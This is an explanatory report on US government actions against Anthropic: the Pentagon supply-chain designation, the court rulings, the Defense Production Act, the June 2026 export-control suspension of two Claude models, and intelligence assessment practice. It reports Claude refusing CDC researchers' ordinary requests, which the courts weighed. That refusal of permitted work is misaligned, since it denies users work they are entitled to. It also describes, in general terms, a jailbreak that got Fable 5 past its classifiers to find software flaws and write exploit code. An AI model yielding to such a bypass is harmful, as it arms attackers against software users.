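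The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. So officials saw the limits as unnecessary as well as improper. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

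Each side has a reasonable case. A commander can't plan around a tool if its maker might dispute what counts as "surveillance" halfway through an operation. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by a think tank close to Trump. But suppliers often know better than buyers what their product can't safely do. Anthropic also could not enforce its limits technically, because it can't see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivery.

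Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that some senators called this position "incoherent" because it treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

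On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using the company's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), by the law firm Willkie, points out that this ban went beyond § 3252.

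Agencies obeyed the posts within hours, although neither was an executive order or cited a statute. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day. The Treasury and the State Department cancelled their use of it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

Hegseth signed the formal designation afterwards, on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the designation also on 4 March. The Pentagon confirmed it publicly on 5 March, the date most accounts give for the designation. That day, the Pentagon's chief information officer also ordered the removal of Claude from military systems within 180 days.

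### The case in California

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because each statute has its own route to court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to the two posts and the § 3252 designation, and issued a preliminary injunction against all three on 26 March. The order did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers by lawful means.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim without a trial. Her most important finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. To find the motive, she relied on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and sanctimonious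 rhetoric, and Michael's memorandum listed its hostile manner in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly, and Lin found that it had not proved this. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The Pentagon had also told the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, so Lin reasoned that accepting the clause would not have protected the company.

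She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which covers sabotage by an adversary. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that Anthropic had no back door into the delivered versions. The statute required a finding on less intrusive measures, but the record did not show which ones the Pentagon had considered. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic had no statutory basis, and the government had denied Anthropic due process by not letting it respond first. Lin treated the earlier DPA threat as further evidence against the Pentagon, because officials would be unlikely to try to compel service from a company they believed to be a saboteur.

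The government won on a few points. Lin rejected another claim, that Trump had violated the separation of powers by exceeding his authority, and she ruled for agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

### The case in Washington

The other lawsuit concerned § 4713, so it went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the judges refused Anthropic's request for an emergency pause, weighing what they called the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference in military procurement during the Iran war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reported that the Pentagon had meanwhile reviewed its designation and upheld it.

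On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "any person" includes a supplier with no hostile intent if its choices might prevent a system from doing what the military needs. The way Anthropic trains Claude could restrict military operations even if the company can't access the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

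The majority also asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in his favour because national security was involved, so the evidence did not need to be strong. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the two pieces of evidence the majority relied on: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly suggested that a military operation would break its terms. Both are weaker than they sound. The record in California shows that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The second is the incident in which Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

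The Pentagon had not given Anthropic the notice that § 4713 normally requires. The majority treated this as a harmless error, one that did not affect the result. It also accepted Hegseth's finding that no lesser measure than exclusion would be enough. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read § 4713 as requiring malicious intent, as § 3252 does, and would have ruled for Anthropic.

The two courts could reach different results on the designations without contradicting each other, because the statutes are worded differently, but their findings on motive conflict. Lin found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic criticized it in public, whereas Katsas and Rao found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The timing partly supports the appeals court, since Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and made it depend on the contract.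 But Amodei had already been arguing his case in the press since January. Lin's finding is most persuasive for the wider measures, because a dispute over one clause doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every contractor's civilian business.

The appeals court's reading of the statute could affect many companies besides Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggests that officials could now use the statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions interfere with the government's needs. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so in principle officials could use it against any of them.

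### Where the dispute stands

Lin's permanent injunction still blocks Trump's government-wide ban, the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, so civilian agencies may use Claude. But the § 4713 order remains in force, so the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts and make contractors remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. Contractors have to remove it only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and they can keep using Claude for other customers.

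On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction was on hold in another appeals court until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so that part of the dispute may also revive.

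Neither side has softened its position in public. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That complaint goes well beyond the two limits in the court record. Meanwhile, other parts of the government have sought Anthropic's help, and even the Pentagon's NSA reportedly began using the company's Mythos model in April.

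Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Its stock market debut suggests that a company with many other customers can survive exclusion from Pentagon contracts alone. A smaller developer that sold mainly to the armed forces would find it much harder to refuse.

### Could Title I remove a model's safeguards?

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the DPA. Whether using it would have worked depends on which of Claude's safeguards he wanted to remove. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, and customers agree to a usage policy. The commercial version also has software that can detect and block harmful use, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this software does not operate on the government version, which leaves the training and the policy.

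The two disputed limits were in Anthropic's usage policy, so removing them would have required only a contract without those clauses, not any engineering. Under the Commerce Department's rules for rated orders, a company can reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such a term, since every customer has to accept one and the Pentagon's version had contained the same two limits from the start. The government could reply that the phrase covers commercial matters such as price and delivery. It could add that a priority order would be worth little if the supplier could decide what the army did with the goods, and that a steel company can't make a rated order conditional on the army using the steel only for hospitals.

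The rule is also the executive branch's own, so a president could have it changed. Congress wrote Title I in broad terms, and the order would concern one contract with one company, so it looks less like a major question than a licensing scheme would. Anthropic could still reasonably argue that the power to prioritize an order doesn't include the power to rewrite it, but a court might well side with the Pentagon, especially in wartime.

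If the Pentagon found that Claude declined to choose targets and ordered a version that would comply, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, because it can't edit a delivered model like ordinary software. The Defense Production Act's rules let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, which could include a retrained model. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reports that lawyers made this point when Hegseth issued his ultimatum. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected a lawsuit if neither side gave way.

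The government's best precedent is from March 2020, when Trump used Title I to order General Motors, a car company, to make ventilators. The statute covers anyone the president finds "capable" of doing the work, and Anthropic can plainly train models. But General Motors had already begun working with a ventilator manufacturer and did not fight the order in court. Anthropic would fight, and it could add a First Amendment claim that the government was forcing its engineers to write something they objected to.

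Title I also does not cover employment contracts, so the government could not make particular researchers stay and do the work. It could punish the company for refusing but would struggle to prove that a reluctant team had deliberately trained a model badly. The DPA is therefore a strong tool for getting more of an existing model, an uncertain one for overriding the company's contract terms, and a poor one for obtaining a model that the company doesn't want to build.

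### Could the DPA stop a training run?

Presidents normally use the DPA to get more of something, but its allocation power can also limit production. During the Korean War, officials restricted civilian uses of copper and aluminium to save metal for weapons. Under the Commerce Department's current rules, an allocation order can require a company to "refrain from taking certain actions". A president could try to use such an order to deny chips or computing to a training run he considered dangerous.

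The president would have to show that this promoted national defence, and could argue that preventing an AI-assisted attack on the power grid does so. That argument fits the definition of national defence but fits the structure of Title I poorly, because Congress gave presidents the allocation power to share out things that defence needs. Controlling the civilian market would also require the findings on scarcity and defence need that Trump made for meat in 2020. Advanced chips might meet that test, but a model that officials want nobody to have would not. H.R. 7688 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also end such civilian controls after a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

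A president might instead stop the run indirectly. Suppose a developer plans to train a model for four months on a cluster of 100,000 chips, and the Pentagon places a rated order for 80,000 of them for the same period. On the remaining 20,000 chips, the run would take twenty months, if it was practical at all. The order would be lawful on its face, and a developer that ignored it would risk prosecution.

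The developer would argue that the Pentagon didn't need the chips. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. A judge could conclude the same about the Pentagon's reason if the 80,000 chips sat idle, or if officials had spent the previous month warning about the model. If the Pentagon used the chips for real military work, the order would probably stand, and the delay to the training run would count as a side effect.

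## Export controls as an emergency stop: the June 2026 directive on two Claude models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to take two frontier models off the market in one evening. It could hardly have done this with the DPA or a purchasing ban. Congress wrote the 2018 act mainly for goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country, and no court has decided whether the order was lawful.

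### How the Act works

The Act lets the president control exports of civilian items that could strengthen a foreign military or harm US foreign policy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list that sorts sensitive items, such as advanced chips and some encryption products, into numbered classes. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's class, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A company can usually sell an unlisted item to a French customer without a licence, but it may not knowingly sell it to Chinese military intelligence. A wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison, as under IEEPA.

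BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export needs a licence even if the item isn't on the list. The letter takes effect when the company receives it, and BIS doesn't publish it. BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about specific customers in China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

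Under the Act, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it, even if nothing crosses a border. This is called a deemed export. For example, an engineer in Seattle who explains a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague on a work visa counts as exporting the design to India. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

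The president can use these powers without declaring an emergency, because the Act grants them permanently. Since the Act replaced the IEEPA-based controls in 2018, presidents have not had to renew the powers, and Congress has had no fast-track vote to challenge a control.

Congress also exempted most of the Commerce Department's work under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and how people can challenge them. Commerce can therefore impose a control without first proposing it for public comment, and a company can't bring the usual lawsuit claiming that the agency acted arbitrarily.

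### The brief control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, BIS put AI model weights on the control list for the first time. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The rule restricted the transfer of the weights, so a foreign customer could still have used a model that stayed on its developer's servers.

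The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, which BIS said would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with other countries (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025). BIS did not formally delete the control until a new chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In June 2026 the control was still in the regulations, but the department had said it would not enforce it, and Lutnick instead used a letter to one company.

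### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. The company sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had set them to also block many harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

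Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite the classifiers, a technique known as a jailbreak. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. After the government learned of the finding, Amodei had several calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune (2026).

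Accounts of the final hours differ in emphasis. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. According to the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael of the Pentagon later said the company was under export controls within two hours of refusing.

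Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick did not explain why. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

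Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening and left its older models running. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access in the middle of an evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Writing in National Law Review, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software to trace every internal tool that might call the models, since a foreign employee could be using a model through one of them without knowing it.

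Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and intense daily talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the department knew exactly which organisations would use it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

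Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. In a longer list of commitments, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing for joint research, though some of this continued existing work. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

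### Was the danger real?

The government has not published its evidence, so its case must be pieced together from what officials told reporters and posted online. Sacks said the jailbreak gave a user the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem.

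The argument for acting quickly doesn't depend on either remark. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards keep the public from using them. Officials who learn that one safeguard has failed can't tell within hours how many others will fail the same way, and a foreign intelligence service could do a lot with the model over a weekend. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's case persuasive for this reason. On that view, the cautious course is to stop the exports first and settle the technical dispute afterwards.

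Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that officials had given it only spoken evidence. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over a single one would halt new releases by every developer. The company later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code as Fable 5.

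More than 100 security experts and executives, some from Adobe and Nvidia, sided with Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June. They called Mythos "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. They warned that the ban took a useful tool from defenders while Chinese developers were only months behind (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*).

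Anthropic ran the comparison and had a stake in the result. But the outside experts broadly agreed with it, and the company says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing unit, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the danger on 12 June was smaller than officials feared. Officials did not have the results of Anthropic's later tests when they acted, so a pause of a few days looks defensible. An eighteen-day ban is harder to justify on the public evidence, as is giving the company less than two hours to respond.

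Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Hegseth used the occasion to celebrate throwing the company out of the Pentagon "forever". The quick settlement counts against this suspicion, because officials who mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic could have kept its best-known product offline for much longer.

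### Why the June order gave no protection

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the letter. Section 3(c) of the order rules out mandatory licensing only under that section. It left Lutnick's power under the 2018 Act intact, because a president can't repeal a statute by executive order. Trump could have told Lutnick never to use that power on AI models, but he didn't, and he could have withdrawn such an instruction at any time.

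Cooperating with the government did not protect Anthropic either. Before the launch, it had worked with American and British officials and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. The order does not promise immunity to a developer that submits a model for testing. To end the ban, Anthropic offered several things that the order asks companies to volunteer, such as early access for government testers. The letter shows how officials can use a compulsory power under one law to get cooperation that is voluntary under another.

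### The authorities in the letter

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But Lutnick restricted every foreigner in the world and named no military intelligence use. According to Fortune, Anthropic says officials did not raise Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

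The department could answer that a ban limited to the listed countries would not stop a Chinese officer from opening an account from Toronto under a false name. That would explain why Lutnick restricted Canadian customers, but not why he restricted Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company can identify. Rozenshtein points out that restricting them could exclude some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

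The other provision is the part of the Act on "emerging" technologies essential to national security. It fits this case better because it allows interim controls, including by letter to one company. But Congress expected several agencies to identify these technologies first, with notice to the public. On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed that process, what facts supported his finding about military intelligence, and whether the capability that worried him was unique to Anthropic.

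### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions apply only to exports. Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to shorten a contract. Her request goes to a data centre, the model runs there, and a few paragraphs of text come back. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might claim to control in this exchange: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Model weights fit most easily under export control law because they are the technology itself. But they never leave the company's servers, so a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign staff but not a lawyer in Toronto who uses the models.

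A model's answers could sometimes count as exports. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, and the control list covers some hacking tools. Commerce could reasonably argue that Anthropic had exported controlled technology if the model sent working attack code to someone in Toronto, but not if it shortened a contract for them. To justify banning all answers in order to stop a few, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those few from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

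The remaining question is whether access to the models counts as an export, and the department's earlier statements suggest that it does not. BIS had long advised cloud companies that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In 2016 the bureau also explained that someone who could access a technology has not necessarily received it. A Fable user never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design.

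The department's best argument is that foreign users could distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which a programmer can read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. The comparison isn't exact, because distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing source code. Even so, a measure against distillation would target accounts that send millions of questions rather than everyone with a foreign passport.

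Congress's actions also suggest that the government lacks this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale reports that Commerce had lobbied for it, apparently because officials believed they needed it. BIS nonetheless issued its November rule on chips rented abroad, and now claims that a 2023 regulation had already banned Chinese companies from renting them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. Even if the November rule survives in court, it might not help much with models, because BIS attached many of its requirements to shipments of chips, which are plainly exports, and using a hosted model involves no shipment.

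The one power in the Act that covers services lets the president control what Americans do to support foreign military, security or intelligence services. He could use it to make Anthropic close an account the company knew belonged to the Chinese army, but not to cut off the foreign public.

### A rule about foreigners that shut out Americans

The government could argue that it had not recalled the models in the United States, since Lutnick's letter still allowed Anthropic to serve citizens and permanent residents. Makers of military equipment already check the nationality of employees who handle controlled designs. On this view, if Anthropic had no system for telling its users apart, building one was part of complying with the law, as it is for any exporter.

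This defence has some force, but most of the domestic damage came from the deemed-export part of the letter, which covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from citizens, so it had to shut everyone out. If Lutnick had restricted only users abroad, Anthropic could have blocked them by location. Some would have disguised where they were, but most Americans would have kept their access. The deemed-export part also had the weakest legal basis. The Harvard essay argues that the department had no authority over foreign users inside the country if answering a question does not "release" the model's technology.

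Statements by the government's side could also hurt it in court. Sacks and Michael both said officials first wanted Anthropic to withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when it refused. A challenger would say the officials wanted a domestic recall, which no statute authorises, and used a law about foreigners to get one. The government would answer that withdrawing the model was the only way to stop foreign access that day. A judge would probably accept that for a ban lasting a few days. It would be much less convincing after six months, by which time the company could have built nationality checks and the department could have narrowed its letter.

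### Code as speech

An AI developer might also argue that a licence requirement violates the First Amendment. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government controlled the export of strong encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, by two votes to one. The judges held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas. They also held that the government had required permission for this speech without setting clear standards or firm deadlines for officials, or giving applicants a proper route to court.

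Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code online for his class. The Commerce Department said he could export the code in a printed textbook chapter but needed a licence to export it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* the appeals court agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code, but told the trial judge to weigh what code can do against what it expresses.

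Neither ruling settled whether the licence requirement was constitutional. The appeals court withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The *Junger* court sent its case back to be reconsidered under the new rules.

Both men wanted to publish something that other people could read, and Anthropic does not publish Fable's weights or code. Their cases would do more for a developer that posts its weights online or a researcher who publishes training code. A company that runs a hosted model would have to argue that the model's answers are speech, which courts have barely begun to consider. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech, in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death. But she let the company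 rely on its users' right to receive speech. That would be a better argument for Anthropic too, since millions of Americans lost a tool for writing and finding information.

*Bernstein* is most useful on procedure. Lutnick's licence requirement had no stated reasons, no published standard and no end date, and Congress has ruled out the ordinary way of challenging it in court. A judge who accepted that Fable's answers are speech would find those features hard to approve, but one who saw the model mainly as a machine for performing tasks would probably never consider them.

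### Getting the question before a judge

Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing, so the first lawsuit came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and it said losing Fable 5 threatened its existence. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argues that no class on the control list covers access to a cloud-hosted model. It also claims that the model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from IEEPA.

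Because of the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, a challenger like Legion has to show that the government violated the Constitution or very clearly exceeded its power. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not let Commerce blacklist it over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to halt the listing because any error in reading the statute was not obvious enough. In 2025 the Supreme Court likened claims of this type to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate throw in American football that rarely succeeds. Legion's argument about the word "export" is a good one, but a judge could find the department's reading doubtful and still uphold the letter because that reading isn't plainly wrong.

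The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed the main reason for an injunction. A series of short bans could escape review in the same way.

### Other developers

No similar letter to another AI developer appears to have become public by early December 2026, though BIS sends them privately and a company might prefer not to disclose one. The government has not dropped the threat. In October, Michael, speaking as the Super Intelligence Force vice chair responsible for dealing with the laboratories, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited the old limits on encryption as a precedent. He was treating export controls as a penalty for companies that don't cooperate, which is hard to reconcile with the June letter's stated legal basis, the risk of use by foreign military intelligence.

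Anthropic's complaint is about procedure. In its statement of 12 June, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in a statute. In October it told California's governor that officials should have to ask a court to block a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. House members have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order a company to shut down a model that endangers lives or the economy. In September a bipartisan group of senators discussed a power to block releases, subject to challenge in federal court, but Congress left for the elections without acting on it.

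## How intelligence assessments are made and reach the president

Several of the powers a president can use against an AI company depend on claims about foreign threats. IEEPA requires a threat from abroad, and Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. Judges rarely question such claims, so their accuracy depends largely on how carefully the intelligence agencies establish the facts and how well the president understands them.

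### From a question to an assessment

Intelligence agencies usually describe their process as a cycle. The president might ask whether a foreign laboratory has trained a model equal to the best American one. Officials set the question, collectors gather information, analysts assess it, and briefers deliver an answer, which often prompts another question.

National Security Council staff first have to make the question precise. A model might match the best American one at writing software but not at breaking into computers, and the president would care about the difference. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) then decides how much effort the question deserves, using the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a list of subjects ranked based on the president's guidance. A high rank helps a question about AI compete with one about Iranian missiles for satellite time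 and translators.

The CIA might recruit an engineer at the laboratory, and the NSA might try to intercept its managers' messages. Satellites can photograph its data centres and their power lines. Analysts can read the laboratory's papers and test any model it has released. Much of the secret material arrives encrypted or in a foreign language, so specialists have to process it before an analyst can use it.

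Analysts then look for the best explanation of the evidence. If the foreign model gets a very high score on a public test, the laboratory may have made a real advance, or it may have trained the model on the test questions. An analyst at the CIA might trust the engineer's account, while one at the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, thinks the laboratory has too few chips. They try to agree on a text, and if they can't, they should tell the reader they disagree.

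A recorded dissent may still be ignored. In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, saying the evidence did not make a compelling case. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

### What the president might read

The answer can reach the White House in several forms.

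| Document | What it contains | Who sees it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw report | One source's claim or one intercepted message, with a note on reliability | Analysts, and sometimes senior officials | Hours to days |
| President's Daily Brief (PDB) | Short analyses of a few subjects | The president and a few officials he chooses | Appears daily; an item may take days to write |
| National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) | The whole intelligence community's judgement on one question, with dissents | The president, senior officials and the intelligence committees of Congress | Usually months, or a few weeks in a hurry |
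| Annual Threat Assessment | An unclassified survey of threats worldwide | Congress and the public | Once a year |

A raw report might record only that managers at the laboratory celebrated a test result. The report could be more vivid than an NIE and still be wrong, because nobody has yet compared it with other evidence. A PDB item would include that comparison in about a page. For an NIE, the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the DNI, would ask every agency with relevant knowledge to debate the wording. The public Threat Assessment might give the conclusion in one sentence without the evidence, so outsiders could not check it.

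Presidents have taken their daily briefing in different ways. The briefing began in 1961 as a booklet small enough for John F. Kennedy's jacket pocket. Richard Nixon received his through Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, who put his own memorandum on top. George H. W. Bush, a former CIA director, read it with a CIA officer in the room, and George W. Bush questioned briefers roughly six days a week. Barack Obama often read it alone on a tablet. Trump preferred to listen and look at charts in his first term, and early in his second he reportedly sat for the briefing less than once a week.

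A president who reads alone may still be well informed, but he can't ask an analyst how good the source is. People who don't have to meet intelligence analysts' standards also compete for his attention. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly talked Trump out of signing the AI order in May 2026, and researchers at Amazon produced the finding that led to the ban on Anthropic's models.

### Words, percentages and confidence

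A 1951 US intelligence estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing likelihoods as percentages in two of its main publications. The 2002 estimate on Iraq still used expressions of confidence without explaining them, and in 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether analysts express uncertainty properly. The Director of National Intelligence responded in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, with minor amendments since), ties each expression of likelihood to a range of probabilities.

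| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Analysts should take their terms from one column and not mix them with the other.

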